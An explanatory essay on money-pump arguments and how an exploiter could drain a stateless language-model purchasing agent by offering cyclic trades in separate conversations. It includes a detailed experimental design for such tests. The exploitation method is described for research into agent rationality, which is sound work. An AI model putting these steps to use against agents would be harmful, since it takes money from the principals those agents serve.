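# Money pumps spread over separate conversations with language model agents that have no persistent memory

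## What a money pump is, and what a language model forgets

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, each on its own merits, and that leaves the agent with what it started with but less money. Philosophers and economists have used the idea since the 1950s to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational in people. Language model agents are programs that use a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, to carry out tasks like buying and selling for somebody. They are a new case because many of them start each conversation with no record of the previous one. Someone could run a money pump on such an agent by making each offer in a separate conversation, and the agent would lose money without ever seeing more than one trade at a time.

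### Cyclic preferences and the standard pump

Here, an agent prefers one thing to another if it tends to choose the first when it can have either. Most people expect preferences to form an order, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Cyclic preferences don't form an order. An agent that has them prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever of the three it holds, it would rather have another.

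Cyclic preferences can come from rules that look sensible. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) collects several examples. In one, an agent judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever option wins on at least two. Suppose the agent is comparing printers A, B and C. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on price; B, C, A on speed; and C, A, B on reliability. Then A beats B on price and reliability, B beats C on price and speed, and C beats A on speed and reliability. A purchasing agent could therefore follow the rule exactly and still have cyclic preferences.

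Suppose this agent owns A and has $100, and each swap to something it likes better is worth at least $1 to it. An exploiter, who offers the trades and keeps a record of them, makes three offers in turn.

| Step | Offer | Agent then holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A | $100 |
| 1 | C in exchange for A and $1 | C | $99 |
| 2 | B in exchange for C and $1 | B | $98 |
| 3 | A in exchange for B and $1 | A | $97 |

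The agent accepts each offer because it prefers what it would get to what it has. It ends up with A again, but $3 poorer. The ordered list of offers is called the trade chain. The order matters because the agent would refuse if the exploiter started by offering B for A. If the agent's preferences stay the same, the exploiter can repeat the round, and thirty-three rounds would take $99.

The dollar stands in for whatever the agent would be willing to pay. Gustafsson reasons that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so they should be willing to pay some price, perhaps a tiny one, to swap. In his version the agent pays only for the last trade, which is enough because it still pays for A when it could have kept A for free.

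### What the argument was meant to show

The first example of this kind appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). A Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference outweighs the rank. His department head, who knows all this, offers him the associate post in place of the assistant one for $25, and Mr. S. accepts. He pays another $25 for the full professorship. The department head then calls him back, because Mr. S. would now rather be an assistant professor. Davidson and colleagues credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. The name "money pump" came ten years later.

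They took a rational choice to be one where the chooser prefers no other alternative to the one selected. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice, because whichever of the three jobs he picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant the payments to prove anything further. Later writers used the payments to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. As Gustafsson states the argument, an otherwise rational agent with such preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew beforehand what offers were coming. He includes this foreknowledge because losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. But in the simple three-trade version, an agent that knew the offers beforehand might avoid the loss by using foresight or sticking to a plan, so Gustafsson builds further versions to rule out those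 responses.

A Dutch book, the betting counterpart of a money pump, is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, even though the agent considers each one fairly priced. For example, an agent that puts the chance of rain at 60 percent and the chance of no rain also at 60 percent will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way.

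Both arguments can be read as exposing a flaw in a person's opinions or preferences, rather than as warnings about swindlers. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that crooked bookmakers are rare and that one can always refuse to do business with them. For Lewis, the problem is that a person who is open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Gustafsson has taken a similar line on money pumps, treating the lost money as a vivid sign of preferences that cannot settle a choice.

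Levy is not convinced that cyclic preferences always have this defect. He uses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. To Maurice, staying at home would look cowardly if the alternative were the mountains, but not if it were Rome. Offered all three at once, he may happily go to Rome. One could reply that Maurice has no cycle, because staying at home instead of climbing and staying at home instead of visiting Rome are different options to him. Davidson and colleagues similarly argued that if a thing changes in value from one day to the next, the thing today and the thing tomorrow count as two alternatives. But Broome pointed out that anyone who redescribes the options in every case will never find a cycle, so the argument needs a limit on redescription. In the trade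 chain, the A that the agent gets back at the end must be the same as the A it traded away at the start, in every respect the agent could sensibly care about.

### Why a language model keeps nothing between calls

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. What it can do depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing the model. A second call can use information from the first only if someone includes it in the new prompt.

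A model's forgetting is hard to notice in a chatbot. When a person types a follow-up question, the reply fits what came earlier only because the software around the model has supplied the earlier conversation again. Developers who build on Claude, the AI company Anthropic's family of models, usually have to arrange this themselves. The interface is stateless, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, so each request carries the full history. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation. Both companies also offer to store a conversation on their own servers, which saves developers some work but does not change the model. When a developer refers back to an earlier OpenAI response instead of resending it, OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input.

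The earlier turns may not be genuine. Developers can write Claude's side of the conversation themselves, according to Anthropic's guide. If a prompt shows the model agreeing to a trade a moment ago, the model has no separate memory to check that against.

A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while it generates a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens this to a working memory, as distinct from the text on which the company trained the model. Anthropic's flagship models can hold up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A chain of three offers would fit many times over, but a fresh conversation contains nothing from earlier sessions unless someone puts it there, so the model can't refer to the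 earlier trades if nobody has added them.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) repeats a comparison between language models and people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but cannot form new ones. The comparison fits the trading agent fairly well, because the model may be able to explain what a money pump is from its training but have no memory of the dollar it paid on Monday.

Most agents now in use run on a model of this kind. *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains that updating the weights continually is expensive and complicated, so developers generally deploy agents on frozen models, and such an agent cannot by itself learn from use. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) describes how, when a software developer works with an assistant every day, the corrections do not accumulate and the assistant repeats the same mistakes in new conversations.

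The usual remedy is persistent memory, stored information that software carries from one conversation into later ones. In Anthropic's illustration, Claude writes down a user's preference on Tuesday, and on Thursday the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. The model's weights do not change. Whether an agent has such a memory depends largely on settings. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default in Claude's consumer plans and off in the Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on. Users can also open an incognito chat, which adds nothing to memory. So it is not unusual for a conversation to start without memory, though this is no longer the case for every user.

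### What the world keeps

The model forgets its earlier trades, but their results persist outside it. Suppose the agent trades for a principal, the person or organisation whose money and goods it handles, and the exploiter makes one offer a day. On Monday an instance, which is one run of the model on one conversation, swaps A for C and pays $1. On Tuesday a new instance starts. The surrounding software, called a harness, tells it what it has to trade with by putting the current stock and balance in the prompt, which are one C and $99. The exploiter offers B in exchange for C and $1, and the instance accepts. Wednesday's instance reads that the principal has B and $98, and it pays $1 to swap B for A.

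Anyone who read only Wednesday's conversation would find nothing odd in it. An agent that prefers A to B gave up B and a dollar to get A. But the storeroom now contains the same printer as on Monday morning, and the bank account is down $3. The exploiter has notes on all three sales and knows which offer to make on Thursday, while the model has no record of the earlier trades. Mr. S. could have realized what was happening after his second payment. The instance might have realized it too if the harness had copied a bank statement into Wednesday's prompt showing two $1 payments to the same trader, but then the conversation would no longer have been fresh.

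Davidson and colleagues noticed a version of this difficulty in 1955. Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, so each might reflect a momentary ranking that is rational in itself. They wrote that if a preference were only a single choice, nobody could prove how a man ranks more than two things. They thought it more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that last over time, with choices as evidence for them. On this view, the verdict on Mr. S. could change if, for instance, he turned out to have changed his mind between choices.

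That works well enough for one man dealing with one department head. Davidson and colleagues were willing to extend it to firms, families and countries, whose members come and go. It is harder to say what persists across three instances that share the same weights but no text. Each instance showed one preference between two printers, and a cycle takes three, so no single conversation contains a cycle. The principal still lost $3, and it is unclear whom the exploiter exploited.

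## How to test an agent with one trade per conversation

An experimenter can test whether an agent would lose money this way by playing the exploiter. They look for a cycle in the agent's choices, offer each trade in a new conversation, and keep track of the goods and money themselves. The design below follows from the money pump argument. No published study seems to have carried out all of it, but researchers have tried several parts on language models.

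The philosopher Simon Goldstein describes the core of the test in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He imagines asking a model to choose between each pair of three actions, starting over each time so that the model never sees its earlier answers. If its choices form a cycle, someone can then ask, "Would you pay a small price to have A rather than B?" and do the same for the other pairs. Goldstein's argument is about the limits of next-word prediction, so he reports no data. His questions also leave out what the model currently owns, which a real trade has to specify.

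The closest published experiment is about bets instead of trades. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's return falling in a certain range the next day. They asked each question in an independent session, to imitate products where users' questions arrive with no shared context. Then they calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. When they asked all 14 questions at once instead, the inconsistency nearly disappeared in the model they studied most. Nobody placed any bets, though, and the model had no holdings that changed from one session to the next. On money pumps specifically, Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observed that models' intransitive preferences are open to them.

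### Finding a cycle

The experimenter first asks the model which item it prefers in every possible pair, using a separate conversation for each question. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a common format, which presents two options and tells the model to reply only "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can sway models, the experimenters vary it and record how often the model chooses each item. The next step, described in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), is to take three items at a time, ask about all three pairs, and check whether the answers form a cycle. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) also looks for cycles, in choices between resources in an invented problem, and then asks the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove a cycle. The model doesn't trade anything in these experiments.

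Every question should give the model the same role. Andrews recommends this for consistency tests in general, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in one role should agree with its answers in another. In the printer example, each conversation should start with the same description of the firm and its needs. Otherwise a cycle might only mean that the model was choosing printers for three different offices.

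One answer per pair is not enough to establish a cycle, because an agent that chooses at random among three items will produce one a quarter of the time. Its three choices can come out in eight ways, and two of those are cycles. Ten items form 120 groups of three, so random choices would produce about 30 cycles on average. An experimenter can guard against this by repeating each question many times and accepting a cycle only if the model favours A over B, B over C, and C over A in clearly more than half of its answers to each question.

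A fixed ranking with random errors would not produce that pattern, at least if the errors are equally likely to favor any item. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a test that also detects inconsistencies milder than a full cycle. It reports that random noise around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies in any of the models it covers.

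The search may also find no cycle, which leaves the experimenter with no chain of trades to run. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, and the models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent. Cycles are probably easier to find among products that differ on three or more criteria, like the printers.

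### Setting a price

Next, the experimenter needs to know what the agent would pay for each swap, and one way to find out is to ask. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of question, both about a person whose tastes the prompt describes. In an item query, the model gives the most that the person would pay for one item. In an offer-pair query, the model sees descriptions of two items with their prices and says how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

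If all the answers came from one stable set of dollar values, the amounts for going from A to C, from C to B and from B to A would add up to zero, because the loop ends back at A. If they add up to $5, an exploiter could charge at most $5 for one round. The exploiter might pay the agent to make one of the swaps, as long as the other two bring in more. Ford and colleagues make a very similar check, comparing the model's direct answer about two offers with the sum of its answers along a path between them.

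However, an agent may not trade at the price it states. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment in which models chose between gambles and priced them in separate calls with no memory. The models often chose the gamble with the better chance of a small prize, but set a higher selling price for the gamble with the larger prize. Making real offers is therefore a safer way to find the price. The experimenter can offer each swap at $1, $2, $5 and $10, testing each price in several new conversations, and use a price that the agent usually accepts.

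### Making the offers

The experimenter also needs a ledger outside the model, to do the job that a firm's accounts and storeroom would do. For each trade, they then:

1. open a new conversation with persistent memory turned off;
2. enter the standing instructions, and copy in the current stock and balance from the ledger;
3. offer one swap at the chosen price and ask for a yes or a no;
4. record the answer and, if it is yes, update the ledger;
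5. open the next conversation with the new holdings.

The prompt for the second trade might read: "You buy equipment for a small firm. The firm owns printer C and has $99. A supplier offers printer B in exchange for printer C and $1. Reply accept or refuse." The model shouldn't keep the ledger itself, because an arithmetic mistake could break the chain for reasons unrelated to its preferences.

Small changes to this prompt could decide the result by revealing earlier trades. If the standing instructions mention a budget of $100, an instance that sees $99 can work out that somebody has spent a dollar. If the supplier asks whether the firm would like printer A *back*, the instance learns that the firm used to own it. An order number or a thank-you for earlier business also hints at past trades. An instance might refuse a trade because of such a clue, and the experimenter would then underestimate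 how much an agent loses when it knows nothing of the past. Drawing the starting balance at random for each chain helps, because a figure like $99 then doesn't reveal earlier spending.

Revealing too little causes a different problem. As Rabinowicz points out, a money pump is supposed to work even if the exploiter knows no more than the agent. In a fresh conversation the exploiter knows more, so a critic can blame any loss on the agent's missing information instead of its preferences.

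The experimenter can close part of this gap by putting the full price list in every prompt: for $1, the supplier will swap A for C, C for B, or B for A. Each instance then has the plan, but not the number of trades already made. It may also refuse to trade because the list goes in a circle. It would make sense to run the test with and without the list and report the results separately. The test without the list measures how much money somebody could get out of the agent in practice, while the test with it is closer to the philosophical argument, in which the agent knows the offers in advance.

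The prompts should also avoid explaining what a money pump is. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews research by Cherry and Shogren, who found that hypothetical examples of money pumps made human participants' answers more consistent, even when nobody had lost any money.

### A worked illustration

In an invented example, instances agree to pay $1 to swap A for C 90 percent of the time, C for B 80 percent of the time, and B for A 50 percent of the time. If the exploiter makes each offer once and gives up at the first refusal, the chance of completing the cycle is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 percent. Multiplying the rates is valid because each instance receives only its own prompt, so its answer cannot depend on what earlier instances did.

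But the exploiter can repeat a refused offer in a new conversation, because the new instance has no record of the refusal. An offer with a chance *p* of being accepted takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so one with a 50 percent chance takes two. A completed cycle therefore takes an average of 1/0.9 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.5 offers, or about 4.4.

| | Stop at first refusal | Repeat refused offers |
|---|---|---|
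| Chance of completing the cycle | 36% | Close to 100% |
| Average number of offers | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Average loss from completed cycles | $1.08 | $3.00 |
| Loss per offer | $0.41 | $0.69 |

Repeating refused offers takes longer but earns the exploiter more, because stopping when the third offer is refused uses three conversations without completing a cycle.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which may not be true. When Andrews and Sarkar asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each of their questions five times, it gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of them. If a model is that consistent, a 50 percent acceptance rate could mean that it always accepts some wordings of the offer and never accepts others. Repeating a rejected wording would then never work, but once an exploiter had found an accepted wording for each step, they would need only three offers per cycle.

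Another drawback of repeating offers, for the experimenter, is that it works on almost any agent that sometimes says yes. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, with no cycle, but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. It will agree to trade A for C only 10 percent of the time, but it will agree to trade C for B, and B for A, 90 percent of the time. The exploiter can complete a cycle in about 12 offers on average. If the agent decides by flipping a coin, the average is six. So if an exploiter succeeds by repeating offers, we learn that the agent's refusals don't protect it for long, but not that its preferences are cyclic.

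### Adding the past back in

An agent that loses in fresh conversations might have lost just as much with the whole history available, so the loss alone does not show that the missing history made a difference. The experimenter should therefore run the same chain in four ways, or arms, and assign chains to them at random.

| Arm | What the model sees besides the holdings and the current offer |
|---|---|
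| One conversation | All earlier offers and its own replies |
| Fresh conversations | Nothing |
| Accurate record | A correct list of the earlier trades |
| Irrelevant record | An equally long text about something else, such as paper deliveries |

The test includes an irrelevant record because extra text can change a model's answers even when it has no bearing on the question. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding some short, irrelevant notes to their prompts, for example that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70 percent, made the answers much less consistent. Suppose the agent completes 36 percent of chains in fresh conversations, 10 percent with an accurate record, and 12 percent with an irrelevant record. Most of the drop from 36 to 10 percent would then come from the longer prompt, not from knowing the history.

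The one-conversation arm and the accurate-record arm both give the model the facts about past trades, but in a single conversation the model also sees its own replies. It might try to stay consistent with them, or it might fall into a habit of accepting trades. Goldstein thinks that a running conversation removes the in-principle barrier to coherent answers, since the model can take its previous choices into account each time. The experiment would show how often a particular model does so.

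This arm has a human precedent. In a transcript from the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student has repeatedly chosen Bet B over Bet A, but has valued Bet A at 550 points and Bet B at only 400. Lichtenstein sells him Bet A for 550 points, lets him trade it for Bet B, and then buys Bet B from him for 401. Before the last deal, the student says "I'm losing money," but he goes through with it. Once he is down 149 points, he asks how many times they are going to do this and says he sees the point.

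Remembering the earlier trades did not protect the student from exploitation in the first round, but it might well have protected him in the second. An experimenter who stopped after three trades would miss this, so each arm should run for several rounds. Studies with more participants support this. Loomes and colleagues report that when Chu and Chu put people through losing cycles of trades in 1990, the participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit.

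### Controls for agents that just say yes

An agent can complete the trade chain without having cyclic preferences. For example, an assistant that tries to be agreeable might accept any reasonable-sounding offer. Two further tests help rule out this explanation.

In the reverse test, the experimenter offers B for A, C for B, and A for C, each time for an additional $1. An agent with the original cycle should refuse all three, since each swap would leave it with something it likes less. It would never get past the first offer, so the experimenter has to set its holdings by hand before each one. In the identical-item test, the experimenter offers a printer of the same model and condition in exchange for the agent's printer and $1, and almost any buyer should refuse.

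| Type of agent | Original chain | Reverse offers | Identical item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cyclic preferences | Accepts all three | Refuses all three | Refuses |
| Ranks A over B over C | Accepts two | Accepts one | Refuses |
| Always wants something different | Accepts all three | Accepts all three | Refuses |
| Always says yes | Accepts all three | Accepts all three | Accepts |
| Chooses at random | Accepts about half | Accepts about half | Accepts about half |

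Real models will probably mix these types. For instance, a model might accept the original offers 80 percent of the time and the reverse offers 50 percent of the time, which would suggest a preference cycle together with a general tendency to accept offers.

In a test similar to the identical-item test, Buchanan and Foster checked whether models treat the same investment equally under two different labels. This was one of the checks on which models did worst. Moving an option within the menu could change how much a model favoured it. The experimenter should therefore also alternate between "accept or refuse" and "refuse or accept" in the prompts, because otherwise a preference for the first word could look like a preference for a printer.

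### Measuring the loss

The completion rate is the share of chains in which the principal pays for the swaps and ends up with the original item. The experimenter should calculate it from chains that stop at the first refusal, since nearly every chain eventually finishes if the exploiter may repeat offers. Money lost per offer measures how quickly an exploiter could drain the account, and the experimenter can calculate it whether or not repeat offers are allowed. It should include only payments from completed cycles, because a firm that stops with printer C and $99 has spent a dollar but has a printer that its agent preferred.

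The gap between arms is the difference in their completion rates, for example between fresh conversations and conversations with an accurate record. With 100 chains in each arm and completion rates near 36 percent, the margin of error on the gap is about 13 percentage points. Narrowing it to 5 points would take around 700 chains per arm, which is feasible when each trade is a short exchange.

A dollar loss is hard to interpret on its own, since $3 matters more to someone trading pencils than to someone trading printers. Economists have a standard way to scale such losses, the money pump index, which Echenique and colleagues introduced in 2011. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) defines it as the profit an exploiter could make from a cycle of choices, divided by what the consumer spent on those choices.

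In one of Kader's examples, a shopper spends $11 on one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost $8. Later, at different prices, the shopper spends $9 on the second basket when the first would have cost $7. The shopper paid $3 extra for the first basket and later $2 extra for the second, so an exploiter could collect $5, which is 25 percent of the $20 spent. The natural equivalent for the trade chain is to divide the payments by the value of the goods traded. If each printer is worth $200, a loss of $3 on three trades comes to 0.5 percent.

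The index can jump when a choice changes only slightly, as Andrews points out, because a small change in one purchase can make a whole cycle appear or disappear. It is also hard to compute for large sets of choices. With 25 purchases there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten, so Kader estimates the average from random samples. Neither problem matters much for a chain of three printers with fixed prices.

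The result also depends on which goods the researcher treats as the same. *For Love or Reward?* applies the index to people who divided tokens between themselves and either a parent or a stranger. Their losses were small when the researchers treated giving to parents and giving to strangers as separate goods, and much larger when they pooled the two. An experimenter could similarly inflate an agent's losses by counting a printer for the front office and a printer for the warehouse as the same good.

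## The view that one model is one exploitable agent

On one view, the exploiter in the printer example took money from a single agent, the model. The instances on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday were that agent acting three times, just as Mr. S. made all his choices in the same department head's office. The agent forgets its trades, but its preferences are the same in every conversation and form a cycle.

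### One policy behind every conversation

The main reason to count the instances as one agent is that they all run the same weights. Those weights fix a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each answer to each possible prompt. Monday's instance accepted because the policy makes "accept" likely when the firm owns A and a supplier offers C in exchange for A and $1. Any other instance with that prompt would have been just as likely to accept.

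The cycle exists before anybody trades, so a researcher with access to the weights can look for it directly. Buchanan and Foster did this with seven open-weight models. After processing a prompt, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*u*ⱼ/τ) over all tokens, where *u* is the score and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster ended their prompts with "I choose Option" and read off the scores for "A" and "B". They point out that the options in a single prompt can never form a cycle, because each has one score and the scores can be ranked. A cycle can appear only in comparisons of scores from separate prompts.

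Treating one model as one agent fits Davidson and colleagues' view of preferences as lasting dispositions. In their example, the department head could only guess whether Mr. S. had the same preferences at each visit. An experimenter who uses the same weights throughout knows that the model's dispositions have not changed.

### Three trades at the same moment

The conversations can also happen at the same time. Suppose the firm has three branches with identical needs, and each has one printer and its own instance of the purchasing agent. A supplier contacts all three instances at once.

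| Branch | Has | Offer | Has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | C in exchange for A and $1 | C |
| East | C | B in exchange for C and $1 | B |
| South | B | A in exchange for B and $1 | A |

The firm owns one of each printer both before and after the trades, but it has paid $3. The supplier needs no stock of its own, since it can collect the three printers and hand them out again. The model's preferences can't have changed between trades, and no instance has forgotten an earlier trade, because there wasn't one.

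Any of the instances would accept any of the three offers, so moving them around would make no difference. Each instance has the whole cycle in its dispositions, even though its own conversation reveals only one part of it. If three human buyers made the same trades, we would probably blame poor coordination, because each buyer could have an ordinary ranking, with the North buyer preferring C to A, the East buyer preferring B to C, and the third preferring A to B. If the firm moved those buyers around, some of them would start refusing offers.

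### Forgetful players in game theory

Game theorists have a way of treating a forgetful decision maker as one player. They draw a game as a tree of decision points and group the points that a player cannot tell apart into information sets. The player must follow the same rule at every point in a set. A player has perfect recall if they always remember what they knew and did before, and imperfect recall if they don't.

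In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) consider an agent whose source code runs many times, for example because many users deploy it. They write that it can be useful to treat these runs as a single agent even though they don't share information.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall, forgetfulness and absent-mindedness. A forgetful player doesn't remember what they saw or chose earlier. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a soccer player who picks a side for a penalty kick before the whistle and has to pick again just before kicking. She succeeds only if she picks the same side both times, but she has forgotten her first choice.

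An absent-minded player doesn't know whether they have already acted. The standard example is a driver on a highway with two exits, from a puzzle by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and taking neither is worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, he gets 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² on average, which reaches its maximum of 4/3 when *p* is two-thirds. He has to randomise separately at each exit to get this average. If he tossed a coin at home to decide between always exiting and never exiting, he could not average more than 1.

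The agent in the trade chain is forgetful, because an instance that reads "printer B and $98" can't tell whether the firm has always owned B or got it in a trade. If the harness left out the balance, Thursday's prompt would be identical to Monday's, and the agent would be absent-minded as well.

Game theorists can assess a forgetful player by the policy it could have chosen before the game. A policy of accepting all three offers ends with A and $97, while a policy of refusing all three ends with A and $100. The better policy requires no memory. Similarly, the soccer player could decide beforehand to always shoot left. She can't toss a coin before the whistle and follow it at both points, because she would need to remember how it landed. Training could likewise give every instance the same ranking of printers, but it can't give Tuesday's instance a record of what Monday's instance did.

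### The same model for a team

However, game theorists also use imperfect recall to model teams. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde and colleagues) describes how one forgetful player can stand for several people who share a goal but can't communicate freely. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "single meta-player". Two bridge partners are still two people even if we treat them as one player, so being able to model the instances as one player doesn't prove that they are one agent.

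Another problem with relying on this formalism is that it starts by giving the player a numerical payoff for every way the game can end. An agent with cyclic preferences can't supply these payoffs, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. The payoffs in the trade chain must therefore come from somewhere else, presumably from the principal, who would rather have $100 than $97.

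This leaves the shared weights as the main evidence for a single agent. The instances differ from an ordinary team because a developer who retrains the model changes all its future instances at once, while a coach has to correct each bridge partner's mistakes separately. A critic could reply that a thousand clerks who follow the same manual are not one clerk, but clerks also have their own preferences and could ignore the manual. An instance has only the weights and its prompt, so if the prompts give no reason for the cycle, the cycle must come from the weights.

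### Goldstein's derivation of a cycle

None of this shows that language models actually have cyclic preferences. Goldstein argues that they must, because of how they choose words.

His first premise is that a model has to turn probabilities into an answer. In his example, a model assigns probabilities to the word that follows "long explanations of AI are", with 0.4 for "dull" and 0.3 each for "fascinating" and "irrelevant". The software then picks a word, either by greedy selection, which always outputs the most likely word (here "dull"), or by sampling, which draws a word at random according to the probabilities.

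His second premise is that an ideally rational model's probabilities are semantically coherent, that is, they depend on what sentences mean and fit together across questions. For instance, the probability of "yes" to "is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" to "is A not true?". Even with this assumption, greedy answers can contradict each other. Suppose A and B can't both be true and the model gives each a probability of 0.4. It will say no to A and to B, but yes to "A or B", which has a probability of 0.8.

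Goldstein then applies the same reasoning to choices. He imagines a model that spreads its probability over several rankings of three actions. Each time someone asks it to choose between two of the actions, its probability of choosing one is the total probability of the rankings that place that action above the other.

| Ranking | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
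| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| **Likeliest answer** | | **A (0.6)** | **B (0.6)** | **C (0.6)** |

With greedy selection, the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking in the table contains a cycle. The cycle appears because a different majority determines each answer, just as a different pair of criteria determined each comparison of printers. If the model's answers to trade offers follow the same probabilities, it will accept every trade in the chain.

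With sampling, this model would accept each offer 60 percent of the time, so an exploiter who stopped at the first refusal would complete about 22 percent of chains. Goldstein nevertheless considers sampling worse than greedy selection, because he thinks a model that samples can be money pumped whenever it gives some probability to two different rankings.

The derivation is about separate instances, so Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which exists only within one conversation.

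### How far the derivation reaches

The table shows that a semantically coherent model can have cyclic preferences. Goldstein makes the stronger claim that models are guaranteed to have them if they spread their probability over enough rankings, but the number of rankings doesn't determine whether there is a cycle. Suppose that A, B and C are a small, a medium and a large printer, and that the model never ranks the medium one last. It gives a probability of 0.3 to A, B, C; 0.3 to B, A, C; 0.2 to B, C, A; and 0.2 to C, B, A. It therefore chooses B over A with probability 0.7, B over C with 0.8, and A over C with 0.6. This model spreads its probability over as many rankings as Goldstein's, and more evenly, but its greedy choices follow the order B, A, C.

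Greedy selection also cannot produce a cycle if one ranking has more than half of the probability, because every choice will then agree with that ranking. Goldstein acknowledges later in the paper that much depends on whether a model is unsure only between rankings that largely agree.

His claim about sampling also needs correcting. Take a model that sometimes ranks three printers A, B, C and sometimes B, A, C. Both rankings put C last, so the model never chooses C over A or B, and its three pairwise choices can't form a cycle. The model can still lose money by paying a dollar to swap B for A in one conversation and another dollar to swap A for B in the next, but that loss comes from an unstable preference between two printers rather than a cyclic preference among three.

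Measurements suggest that cycles are possible but far from guaranteed. Buchanan and Foster's experiment was close to Goldstein's setup, because each model chose in isolated sessions, with a single token and no reasoning. When a model's first two choices among three investments implied a third, its actual third choice agreed in 85.7 percent of sets for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the lowest rate, and in 100 percent for four of the twelve models. Buchanan and Foster had first averaged out the effect of option order, which a real exploiter could have used. Models have done worse on other tasks. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), 60 percent of the sets of moral choices fitted a single ranking, and Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence in models' forecasts.

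Goldstein also considers two ways a model could fail to be semantically coherent. It might treat some questions as primary, answer "A or B?" and "B or C?" in the ordinary way, and then make its answer to "A or C?" agree with those two. Its choices would be consistent, but its probabilities would no longer match the text it learned from, which includes writing by people who prefer C to A. Alternatively, the model might be certain of every answer. Goldstein replies that training penalises extreme predictions and that predicting varied text requires varied probabilities. He concludes that training for accuracy pushes a model away from both alternatives.

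### Training that rewards good choices

This reply assumes that training rewards a model for predicting text. Developers usually train models further, on other goals, before releasing them. Goldstein sets this later stage aside in a footnote because a model that has gone through it still assigns probabilities to words, but the later training changes those probabilities. If a developer rewards a model for picking the better of two printers, the model earns the most reward by giving that printer all the probability, no matter how many human writers would have picked the other one.

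Buchanan and Foster show that developers can train a chosen preference into a model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to value each investment at μ − β*R*, where μ is the expected return, *R* is a measure that rises with risk, and β sets how much the risk counts. They used two values of β, one to make the model almost indifferent to risk and one to make it more cautious, and trained it to favor each option according to the difference in value. Its choices matched both targets closely. If a model reproduced such a formula exactly in every conversation, greedy selection could not produce a cycle, because every investment would have a single value. The model would still be choosing words by their probability, so choosing that way does not rule out consistent preferences. However, the training covered only one kind of choice and may not carry over to printers.

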